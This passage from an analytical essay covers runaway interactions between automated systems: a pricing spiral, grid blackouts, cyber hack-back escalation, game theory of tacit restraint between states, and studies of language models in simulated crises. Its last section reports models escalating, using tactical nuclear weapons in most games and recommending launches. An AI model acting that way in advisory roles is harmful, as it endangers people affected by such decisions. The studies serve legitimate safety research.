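The mild outcomes of market crashes result from both the machines and the backstops. Let *c* be the chance that a dangerous fall would do lasting damage if nobody intervened, and *f* the chance that the backstops fail to prevent that damage. The chance that a dangerous fall does lasting damage is then *c* × *f*.

Suppose that 60 dangerous falls have passed without such damage. By the earlier rule for records without a disaster, *c* × *f* is at most about 5%. If the backstops fail half the time, *c* is at most about 10%, and the machines' interactions are fairly safe by themselves. If the backstops fail only one time in 20, *c* could be as high as 100%, so all 60 falls might have ended in disaster without a backstop.

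The true value of *c* is probably well below 100%, because many prices recovered without a halt. Prices of American government bonds did so in October 2014, as did those of thousands of shares that jumped for less than a second. But even those recoveries depended on traders who trusted a clearing house or a bank to settle their purchases and expected to profit from a price that was too low. An outsider can help end a market crash by buying, but a government that wants to calm two armed neighbours has to persuade both, and their machines may act before it can.

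## Whether runaway reactions between machines occur outside finance

Two online booksellers' pricing programs once drove each other's prices into the millions of dollars, although each program reacted only once a day. This runaway reaction is unusually simple to analyze because both pricing rules are known to several decimal places.

### A $23.7 million book about flies

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen saw two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, on sale at Amazon for more than $1.7 million each. He followed the listings for over a week and worked out how the sellers set their prices. The AI Incident Database reprints his account in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011).

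Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. A full day therefore multiplied bordeebook's price by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

After *n* days the price had grown by a factor of 1.2684^*n*, which increases without limit because 1.2684 is greater than 1. At that rate a price doubles about every three days and takes 51 days to climb from $134.97 to $23,698,655.93, the book's peak on 18 April.

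Each rule made sense for its owner. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and needed a markup because it would have to buy profnath's copy to fill an order. But with profnath's rule in place, any markup above 0.17% made prices grow. Anyone who had tested profnath's program alone would have expected it to push prices down.

On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because somebody had noticed the spiral, and bordeebook's program then set its price at $134.97. One seller could end the spiral alone without losing anything. The spiral did little harm, because nobody had to buy at the inflated prices and used copies were available from $35.54.

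### Electricity and computer networks

Runaway reactions do more damage when they affect everyone connected to a system. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power in Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes a feedback loop in the grid's voltage. Many generators help keep the voltage down while they are connected, but each also has a protective switch that disconnects it if the voltage gets too high. Each disconnection removed some of that help, so the voltage rose further and more generators reached their limits.

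Spain lost 355 megawatts (MW) of generation at 12:32:57, another 727 MW at 12:33:16 and 928 MW a second later. By 12:33:21 the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. Equipment that could have lowered the voltage was available, but staff had to connect it by hand, and about 42% of its capacity was still unconnected at 12:32. The automatic emergency system cut off customers, which helps when a grid is short of power but can't fix excess voltage. The panel found several causes, including protective switches whose settings broke the rules, so the blackout is only partly evidence about machines that worked as intended.

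Data centres in northern Virginia dropped off the grid on 10 July 2024 because two sensible rules with different owners interacted. *Incident Review*, by NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, explains that automatic equipment tried to reconnect a damaged power line three times from each end. With the original fault, this produced six brief voltage dips in 82 seconds. Many data centres had a rule to switch to backup power after three dips within a minute, and to stay there until a person reconnected them. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first, and demand immediately fell by about 1,260 MW. The day's total loss was about 1,500 MW, and *Data Center Event* (Bauer, 2025) puts the number of sites involved at roughly 60.

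In a larger event in the same region on 22 July 2026, data centres drawing 2,970 MW disconnected after a line failed, according to the grid operator PJM. The voltage then rose, and data centres drawing another 1,099 MW disconnected. Each megawatt in the first wave led to about 0.37 in the second, well below the threshold of 1, and PJM had supply and demand back within the permitted range in nine minutes. Six days before the event, the federal energy regulator had ordered NERC to write enforceable standards for data centres, but the requirement to stay connected through a brief voltage dip is not due until 2027.

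The data centres and generators were protecting their own equipment, not competing with one another. Batteries in Belgium are closer to rival traders, because their owners compete to profit from a price that the grid operator publishes every minute. The price rewards anyone who helps to correct a shortage or surplus of power. Suppose the grid is 100 MW short. Discharging 50 MW of batteries halves the shortage, but discharging 300 MW creates a surplus of 200 MW. The owners see the new, low price about two minutes later and all start charging, which leaves the grid 400 MW short. The balance then swings between that surplus and that shortage, although on average the grid is still 100 MW short.

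Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues (2026), in *Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models*, found this pattern when they added simulated batteries to Belgian market data from 2023. The imbalances grew from minute to minute, but the 15-minute averages used to settle payments hardly changed. With 200 MW of batteries, the operator's balancing costs fell by about 12.5%. With 450 MW or more, those costs were higher than with no added batteries, yet the battery owners still made money and so had little reason to stop. The simulated owners ignored their own effect on the price, and real owners might learn to allow for theirs. But Lips and Lens (2025), in *Insights from Game Theory into the Impact of Smart Balancing*, also found, in a model with only two firms, that such reactions can cause large oscillations.

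A shared price can synchronise buyers even without a feedback loop. In *Econophysics of adaptive power markets* (2013), Krause, Börries and Bornholdt simulated a million consumers who put off tasks such as washing until electricity was cheap. Demand sometimes reached more than 100 times its average, even though the consumers' purchases did not affect the price.

Harmful interactions can also occur between machines with the same owner. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, traced a long outage in October 2025 to its own automated system for managing internet addresses. According to InfoQ (2025), the fault was a race condition, meaning the result depended on which of several processes finished first.

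### The "flash war" argument

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official, applied the lesson of the 2010 crash to weapons in a speech on 13 April 2015 to diplomats meeting in Geneva under a UN weapons treaty. The Center for a New American Security, the Washington research institute where he works, published the text as *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). Mark Gubrud, who campaigns for a ban on autonomous weapons, wrote that week in The New Atlantis (2015) that critics had been making the same comparison for years.

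Scharre argues that automated weapons have an advantage in speed. An attack by many rockets can overwhelm human operators, and at least 30 countries already had defences that could fire without waiting for permission. A person supervised these systems and could switch them off, an arrangement Scharre calls "on the loop", as opposed to "in the loop", where the machine waits for approval. If rival states automate more of their forces to gain speed, their machines will meet, and nobody will be able to predict how they will react to one another because the states will have kept their algorithms secret. False data, hacking or a malfunction could start a clash, and the machines may escalate it before a supervisor can intervene. Scharre called the result a "flash war".

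Scharre later developed the argument in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report on catastrophic accidents with weapons that choose their own targets. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), he added that regulators had contained flash crashes with trading halts, which battlefields lack.

Reactions too fast for people to interrupt, which Scharre blames for the 2010 crash, were only part of what happened. The fund group's program had been selling for 13 minutes when the exchange paused trading. Somebody at the firm could presumably have stopped it, but the people involved didn't know what it was contributing to. Commanders could have the same problem even if they had several minutes to act.

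### A cyber exchange, step by step

In Defense One's *When 'Killer Robots' Declare War*, Velez-Green (2015), then a research intern at CNAS, described how such an exchange might unfold between two countries whose computer defences automatically "hack back". The first five steps below follow his scenario. At the sixth, the cyber exchange could become a war in the ordinary sense.

| Step | What happens | Who decides |
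|---|---|---|
| 1 | Country A breaks into country B's networks to steal information | Officials in A |
| 2 | B's defence traces the intrusion and attacks the computers it came from | Nobody at the time; officials in B had approved automatic counterattacks |
| 3 | A's defence detects this attack and strikes back | Nobody at the time; officials in A had made the same choice |
| 4 | The attacks pass a preset limit, and one defence starts to hit other networks | Nobody at the time; somebody had chosen the limit |
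| 5 | Operators notice and consider switching their defence off | Operators in A and B |
| 6 | Essential services fail, and a military response is on the table | Political leaders |

As with the book, steps 2 to 4 run away if the product of two multipliers is greater than 1. Suppose B's defence responds to every attack with one that disables 0.9 times as many computers, and A's responds with one that disables 1.3 times as many. Each round multiplies the damage by 0.9 × 1.3 = 1.17. An attack on 10 computers grows into one on about 1,100 after 30 rounds, which takes an hour if each response takes a minute. If A's multiplier were 1.1, the product would be 0.99 and the attacks would slowly shrink.

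B's officials can't tell whether their restrained rule could lead to escalation unless they know A's rule. The two countries could agree that no response may exceed the attack it answers, but if each side overestimated its damage by 10%, the product would still be 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21.

Step 5 is harder here than it was for the booksellers. Profnath lost nothing by resetting its price, whereas the country that stops hacking back first leaves itself open to the other's attacks. Velez-Green calls this a prisoner's dilemma. The operators may therefore choose not to stop the exchange even if they could do so in time.

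### What the market mechanism needs

States already have machines that respond automatically and sensors that detect an attack within seconds, and they keep the rules for both secret. But they lack much of what spread the shock in the flash crash of May 2010.

One thing military systems lack is a common price. A sale of futures in Chicago changed a price that programs across the country were using, so it affected traders who had no dealings with the seller. A shot at one ship doesn't affect another ship 1,000 kilometres away unless somebody reports it. Allies that share radar data could spread a false alarm much as a price spreads the effect of a sale, and voltage linked machines in this way in Spain.

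A clash between states would also involve a few parties instead of the thousands in a market. No other participants would offset the actions of two opposing defences, so the outcome would depend on their particular rules.

Finally, no contract forces a state to fire in the way that a loan can force a trader to sell. The nearest equivalent is the pressure to launch a weapon early because its owner expects to lose it by waiting, as with a missile in a silo whose location the enemy knows. A state can reduce that pressure by putting its missiles on submarines.

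These differences remove some of what made the crash spread. But a crash usually ends when buyers step in to profit from low prices, and nobody profits from absorbing an attack. A runaway reaction also doesn't require a crowd or forced sales. The booksellers had neither, and their programs needed only each other's prices. A flash war would be more like their price spiral than the flash crash it is named after.

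### Objections and replies

Weapons have to travel, which gives people time that traders don't have. A drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour needs 20 minutes to cover 50 kilometres, and a ship that has fired all its missiles must return to port for more. Forces that are close together have less time, since a missile travelling at a kilometre a second covers 50 kilometres in 50 seconds. Scharre accepts much of this in an interview with 80,000 Hours. As summarised by the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, he distinguishes physical war, which logistics slow down, from cyber war, which already runs at machine speed. Cyber damage is often repairable, though, so the greatest danger may be that leaders mistake it for the start of a larger attack.

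States also have strong reasons to keep humans in charge of the decision to go to war. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that hardly any leader would turn a nuclear decision over to a machine. History mostly supports this. In the 1980s the Soviet Union considered a fully automatic system to retaliate if a first strike killed its leaders, but the one it built, Perimeter, left the final decision to officers in a bunker. In September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles, the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on as an attack. He could act on his judgment because the warning did not trigger a launch automatically.

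*AI and Autonomy in War*, from CNA, an American research organisation that advises the military, objects more broadly that common fears about autonomous weapons ignore the larger process through which armed forces use them. It rates the real risk behind these fears as low. But it measures risk by outcomes such as civilian deaths and friendly fire, which is a different question from whether two states' systems would escalate against each other.

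Having a person in charge may also provide less protection than it seems to. *Preventing a flash war*, from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, describes a hypothetical commander whose AI system reports an invasion and recommends a response within minutes. With no time to verify the report, the commander may approve the recommendation. In a fictional history by the American officers Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), American and Chinese leaders authorise a limited nuclear exchange themselves, although neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. These stories show how a flash war could happen even when people make the decisions, but they are not evidence that leaders would behave this way.

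No flash war is on record. By the earlier rule, this would be reassuring only after many encounters in which one could have started, and there have probably been few. Many countries have operated automatic defences against incoming missiles for decades, but two such systems facing each other give each other nothing to shoot at, so their long record hardly tests the argument. A runaway reaction would require machines that hit back at the attacker, and states have little experience with those. States' reluctance to deploy such machines is some evidence that they keep thresholds high, but it isn't evidence of what would happen if a rival's speed began to threaten them.

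### Automated response and its rules in late 2026

Armed forces have automated attacks more than retaliation. By 2025 both Russia and Ukraine were using drones that could steer themselves over the last stretch to a target a person had chosen, because jamming often cut the radio link. In 2015 Scharre had named lost communications as one reason armed forces might want autonomous weapons. No government has announced that it lets machines decide to retaliate against another state.

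Existing rules don't cover most of the flash war scenario. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, but it doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and the version issued in January 2023 excludes cyber operations. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* cites a political declaration on responsible military AI, endorsed by sixty countries, and a November 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. Neither limits how conventional or cyber defences may respond to each other.

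The Geneva talks that Scharre addressed in 2015 later moved to a formal group of government experts. Its mandate was to formulate elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons in time for the treaty's 2026 review conference. The mandate did not specify whether the instrument would be binding.

*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* also describes a possible Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement, under which states would share information about the automated systems they deploy. Even rough information about a rival's rules would help a state judge whether the product of the two multipliers is above 1. Gubrud objected in 2015 that negotiating such "rules of the road" could amount to legalising the weapons, and preferred a ban.

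The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law article proposes a circuit breaker for military AI. A treaty would define a measure of escalation, such as one based on the number of combatants and fronts, and when it rose too fast, every system would pause or scale back its attacks but continue surveillance. No central body could trigger the pause for everyone, as a stock exchange can, so each state would have to build it into its own weapons and trust its rival to do the same. The article concedes that an aggressor might reach its goals while staying just below the threshold. An army that expected a pause would also have a reason to seize ground before it began, much as traders sell ahead of a halt.

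## Whether tacit collusion would carry over to arms races and crises between states

Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs learned to answer a price cut with a cut of their own and then return to the high price, although nobody had told them about rivals or threats. This gives some hope that states could sustain restraint in the same way. Two governments that both hold back on missiles are much like two fuel stations that both charge the high price, since each would gain by cheating alone but both would lose if both cheated. Programs acting for the governments could watch for violations around the clock, respond in proportion, and then return to restraint without loss of face. This would need no treaty, and the public would benefit, whereas drivers pay more when fuel stations collude. The theory of repeated games gives the conditions under which such restraint could hold.

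### The condition for restraint

The political scientist Robert Axelrod, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), studied a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs also suit two states that decide each year whether to arm:

| | B holds back | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A arms | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that each state holds back until the other arms, and then arms for ever. As before, δ is the weight on next year's payoff relative to this year's. A state that cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later year, so restraint is stable if

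3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5

Axelrod's best-known strategy, tit for tat, punishes less severely. It starts by holding back and then copies the rival's last move. A state could exploit it by arming every other year, for payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, which is better than always holding back unless δ is at least 2/3. Most governments probably value next year more highly than that, so the simplest model supports the hopeful argument.

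### When cheating stays hidden

This condition assumes that a state notices within a year that its rival is arming. If the cheat goes unseen for *L* years instead, the cheating state collects 5 in each of them and 1 a year afterwards. Restraint is then stable only if

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ^*L*) + δ^*L*, which means δ^*L* ≥ 0.5

With a discount factor δ of 0.95, restraint holds as long as cheating would be detected within 13 years. A less patient government, with δ at 0.8, would cheat if it expected to stay hidden for more than three years.

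Delays this long have occurred. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and secretly built a large programme to make them. Western governments had suspicions by 1979, but they got their first detailed inside account from a defector in 1989, 14 years after the treaty took effect.

Delegates that are good at spotting violations could shorten the delay, which supports the hopeful argument. They would have more trouble spotting a hidden advantage that was itself a program. SIPRI's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (2019) notes that military capability is hard to assess when it depends on software, so states could easily misjudge what their rivals can do.

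### When cheating disarms the victim

A fuel station that undercuts its rival can't stop the rival from cutting its own price the next day, but a surprise attack may stop the other state from striking back. On the morning of 5 June 1967, Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force, largely on the ground.

Let *q* be the chance that a cheat disarms its victim. The winner then earns 3 a year, because it no longer faces a threat. If the attempt fails, both sides earn 1 a year as before. Restraint now requires

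3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ[3*q* + (1 − *q*)]/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1/(2 − *q*)

When *q* is 1, no δ below 1 is high enough to sustain restraint, because nobody is left to punish the cheat. For smaller values of *q*, the condition looks surprisingly mild. At δ = 0.95, restraint holds until *q* reaches about 0.95.

But this calculation assumes that each state is certain the other will hold back. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) describes a case in which neither side is certain. A householder with a gun meets an armed burglar in the dark. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to and knows that the other thinks the same about him.

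The payoffs show how little suspicion this takes. With δ at 0.95 and *q* at 0.8, state A's total payoffs are as follows, assuming that restraint lasts if nobody attacks this year and that both sides survive if both attack:

| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 60 | 3.8 |
| A attacks | 54.4 | 20 |

A does better by holding back if it is sure of B, but it does better by attacking if it thinks there is more than a 26% chance that B is about to attack. That threshold depends heavily on *q*:

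| Chance that a surprise attack disarms the victim | Lowest δ for restraint | Suspicion that makes attacking first pay (δ = 0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 62% |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 26% |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 9% |

Pricing resembles the first row. A crisis between states whose forces are vulnerable may resemble the last row. If so, even two governments that want peace and know the benefits of restraint could end up at war.

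### Telling defence from attack

Suspicion also grows out of ordinary precautions. In a security dilemma, what one state does to be safer makes another less safe, so both arm. The political scientist Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), argued that its severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether each side can tell the other's defensive weapons from offensive ones. The two variables give four combinations:

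| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous, since even peaceful states must prepare to strike | States may alarm each other, but both can be safe |
| Weapons look different | Peaceful states can identify themselves, but an aggressor can still win | Safest |

A seller can respond to a rival's low price without guessing the motive behind it, because the price takes customers away whatever the motive. But a state that sees its neighbour move missile defences to the border must guess whether they are there to protect cities or to shield an invasion force.

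Software probably pushes states towards the top row of the table, because the same program can often guide a defence or an attack, and a satellite photograph can't show which it is for. Software can also raise a state's estimate of *q* when nothing has actually changed. SIPRI describes a nuclear-armed state that adopts untested technology or changes its nuclear doctrine merely because it believes a rival's AI could defeat its ability to retaliate.

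Price and colleagues describe a fictional war that follows Schelling's logic closely and in which neither side's advisory system malfunctions. The American system detects that Chinese logistics have become active and recommends a show of force. The Chinese system treats the American preparations as the start of an attack and recommends striking first. Chinese leaders agree 45 minutes after the collision at sea that began the crisis.

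### Tacit bargaining in practice

A state bargains tacitly when it tries to influence a rival through its actions instead of through diplomacy. Slow progress in formal talks made this look attractive for arms control in the 1980s, according to a research grant summary on Grantome. *Arms Races and Cooperation* (1985), by the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Siverson, compared tacit bargaining with negotiation and unilateral arms cuts. It considered uncertainty from deliberate deception, poor intelligence, misinterpretation and weak control over one's own side. These problems matter little when two neighbouring fuel stations set their prices.

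Misinterpretation is especially damaging to simple reciprocity. If two states play tit for tat and one mistakes an exercise for a violation, it arms the next year, its rival arms the year after, and they keep alternating. Even if such mistakes are rare, in the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time in each cell of the first table. Each state's average payoff is then (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25 a year instead of 3. States that sometimes choose not to retaliate avoid much of this loss.

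Axelrod's main historical example comes from the trenches of the First World War. British and German units that faced each other for weeks often avoided shooting to kill, retaliated if the other side broke the pattern, and then returned to restraint. Some shelled the same spot at the same time every day so the enemy could keep clear. The truces broke down when headquarters ordered raids, which soldiers found hard to fake because they had to bring back prisoners or show casualties. This is an awkward precedent for obedient machines, because the soldiers were holding back against their commanders' wishes, and machines that followed orders would have kept firing.

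Governments have sometimes shown restraint in an arms race without a treaty. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The pause lasted almost three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 with a large series that it had prepared in secret. Such preparations were harder to detect than the tests themselves. The United States resumed testing two weeks later.

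In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev responded with similar cuts eight days later. No inspectors checked either side. However, both leaders explained their actions publicly, so they communicated far more than the pricing programs did. The Cold War was also ending, and each government may have wanted to get rid of these weapons anyway.

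Tacit restraint failed in the naval race before the First World War. Britain reduced its battleship building after 1906, partly hoping that Germany would follow, but Germany sped up its own programme in 1908. The next year, Britain ordered eight large warships because it feared that German shipyards were secretly ahead of schedule. Germany had far fewer ships ready by 1912 than the British navy had predicted.

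James Fearon points out in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) that states must agree on terms before they can enforce them. Patience (a high δ) makes cheating less attractive, but it also gives both sides more reason to hold out for better terms, because they will live with the result for longer. Two similar fuel stations can settle on the same price, but a naval power and a land power have no equally obvious way to compare ships with tanks.

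### What pricing programs can learn that military ones cannot

The two variants of the condition cover hidden cheating and surprise attack. Arms and crises also differ from pricing in ways that affect whether a delegate could learn restraint at all:

| | Fuel prices | Arms levels | Military crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| How soon a rival sees a breach | Within minutes | Sometimes after years | Often at once, but its purpose may be unclear |
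| Number of rounds | Thousands a year | About one budget a year | A few in a generation |
| Reversing a punishment | Raise the price again | Slow and expensive | Impossible once people have died |
| Stability of payoffs | Fairly stable | Stable until a new weapon appears | May change from hour to hour |
| Learning by trial | Possible | Hardly possible | Only in simulation |

Calvano and colleagues' pricing programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle on their strategies, while a widely used academic dataset lists fewer than 500 international crises across all countries in the century after 1918. No state would let a program acting on its behalf start crises at random to learn from them.

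A restraint that holds in ordinary years can also fail when the payoffs shift. With δ at 0.95, the future loss from cheating is worth 38, so a state will resist a one-time payoff from cheating of up to 41, compared with the usual 5. A new weapon that raised the payoff above 41 would end the restraint even if the rival had never cheated. A known final round would also end it. If both sides know that the game ends in year 10, neither can punish cheating in that year, so both cheat. The threat to punish cheating in year 9 then has no force either, and the same reasoning continues back to year 1.

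Military delegates would therefore have to learn in simulation, against copies of themselves or imitations of the enemy. As with pricing programs, what they learned might not carry over to unfamiliar partners. The models that Tran and Yu trained against copies of themselves never learned to respond to cheating, and delegates trained this way might not either. Two such delegates might coexist peacefully for years without anyone knowing whether either would respond to a violation. Testing them as pricing programs are tested, with a forced price cut, would mean staging a deliberate provocation at the border.

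### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have begun using language models to play the leaders of rival states. Most of these models had no special training for the task, so the experiments show how they behave when they first meet but can't show what they would learn over thousands of rounds.

In one of the first studies, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), eight fictional nations, all played by copies of the same model, chose actions over 14 turns while another model described the consequences. All five models tested showed some escalation. The nations tended to enter arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones, according to the summary in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The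 models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old.

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reported much more violent results with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 nuclear crises against one another or against copies of themselves. In each turn, both sides simultaneously announced an intention and chose an action from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions available, even when it was losing. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other de-escalated only 25% of the time.

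One of Payne's games does resemble tacit restraint. GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns, and neither side went further than nuclear signalling, although one slowly lost territory. But GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one, which fits the argument about a known final round. Other features of the scenarios might explain part of the difference, because Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios instead of adding them to otherwise identical ones. Every game also produced a winner, which gave the models a reason to escalate that real leaders may not have.

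Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested the theory more directly. Copies of one model repeatedly chose between attacking and doing nothing, with outcomes ranked as in Axelrod's game. Any attack ended the game. Each of four models played 20 games under each set of rules, or 320 games in all:

| Rules | Games that ended in war |
|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% |
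| Three players, unknown length | 81.3% |
| Two players, known to last ten periods | 100% |
| Two players who could send public messages | 42.5% |

The differences between the rows match the theory well, but the first row is weak evidence about tacit collusion. An attack ended the game, so nobody could retaliate and the players had no chance to learn reciprocity. Of the 52 wars in that row, 51 began in the first period. The rules also did not specify what a winner would earn afterwards. With Axelrod's payoffs, restraint is worthwhile once δ reaches 0.4 if the winner earns nothing more, but at no δ below 1 if the winner goes on earning 3. The models may have made different assumptions about this. Anthropic's Sonnet never attacked under the first set of rules, while the other three models went to war in 87% of their games.

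The goals that researchers give the models may matter as much as the rules. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The AI players set their own aims, and both sides found ways to avoid war. They still avoided it when one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use followed only when League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, and their players could also propose any move instead of choosing from a list, so they can't say which difference from Payne's design mattered. If the goal mattered, relying on obedient delegates is still a concern, because a state in a border dispute might well give its delegate that goal.

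Some models hold back even where the theory predicts they won't. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models as advisers to a nuclear power in the last round of a game against a rival that couldn't retaliate. When their side was already winning, GPT-5.2 and three other models recommended a launch in all 30 English-language runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended one in 40% of English runs and in no Japanese runs.

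The models faced no punishment, so fear of it can't explain this restraint, which more likely comes from values they absorbed in training. The restraint had limits, since Opus recommended a launch in 90% of English runs when its side would otherwise lose. Restraint that doesn't depend on the rival's behaviour may prevent a war, but unlike the threat of punishment, it gives the rival no reason to hold back.

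A rival can rely on a delegate's restraint only if the delegate is also consistent. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. Each model answered every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not others. The models recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers, but threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model. They chose a threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the two countries' positions.

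The same benchmark included yes-or-no questions about whether a state should cooperate with an arms control agreement. GLM and Gemini answered no about 70% of the time, while ERNIE and GPT answered yes more than half the time. In a small follow-up, Jensen and colleagues let the models reject both options. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating on conditions. The theory of repeated games calls for conditional cooperation, so the yes-or-no format probably makes the models look less capable of reciprocity than they are.

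Few of these studies compare the models with people. One that does, *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), found that human participants also chose more severe actions as a simulated crisis continued, but escalated more moderately than the models did. Rising severity alone is therefore not peculiar to machines. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that open-ended wargames with language models can expose faults in an AI adviser, but should not inform policy or crisis response without an auditable case that they are safe to use. One reason is that the same model may determine both what a state attempts and what happens as a result.

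### Contests between states that resemble pricing

Tariffs are the closest parallel to prices set by algorithms. Governments publish them, can change them within weeks, and can match a rival's increase product by product. A tariff can't disarm the other side, and tariff disputes have enough rounds for a delegate to learn something. Expulsions of diplomats are similar on a smaller scale, because governments often respond by expelling about the same number.

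Routine encounters between coastguards or patrol aircraft also meet many of the conditions for tacit collusion. The same forces meet repeatedly, each can see what the other does, and a single violation usually does little harm. But the stakes can rise suddenly. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter intercepting an American surveillance aircraft collided with it near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. Interceptions had been routine until then, so a delegate that had learned only from them would have had no experience of a fatal collision or a dispute over a detained crew.

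Cyber-espionage happens constantly, but the victim may not notice for months or know whom to punish. Secret weapons programmes pose the same problem, with much more at stake. In a race to build more capable military AI, progress would be hidden, payoffs would change quickly, and the competitors might believe that the winner could disarm the loser. In a nuclear crisis, one mistake could leave no later round in which to respond.

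Governments can make some of these contests more like price competition. Inspections shorten the time that cheating stays hidden, and missiles on submarines reduce the chance that a surprise attack disarms its victim. Hotlines may help too, since wars became less common in Chupilkin's games when the players could send messages. But states would have to talk to each other to arrange inspections and hotlines, and tacit collusion arises without such communication.
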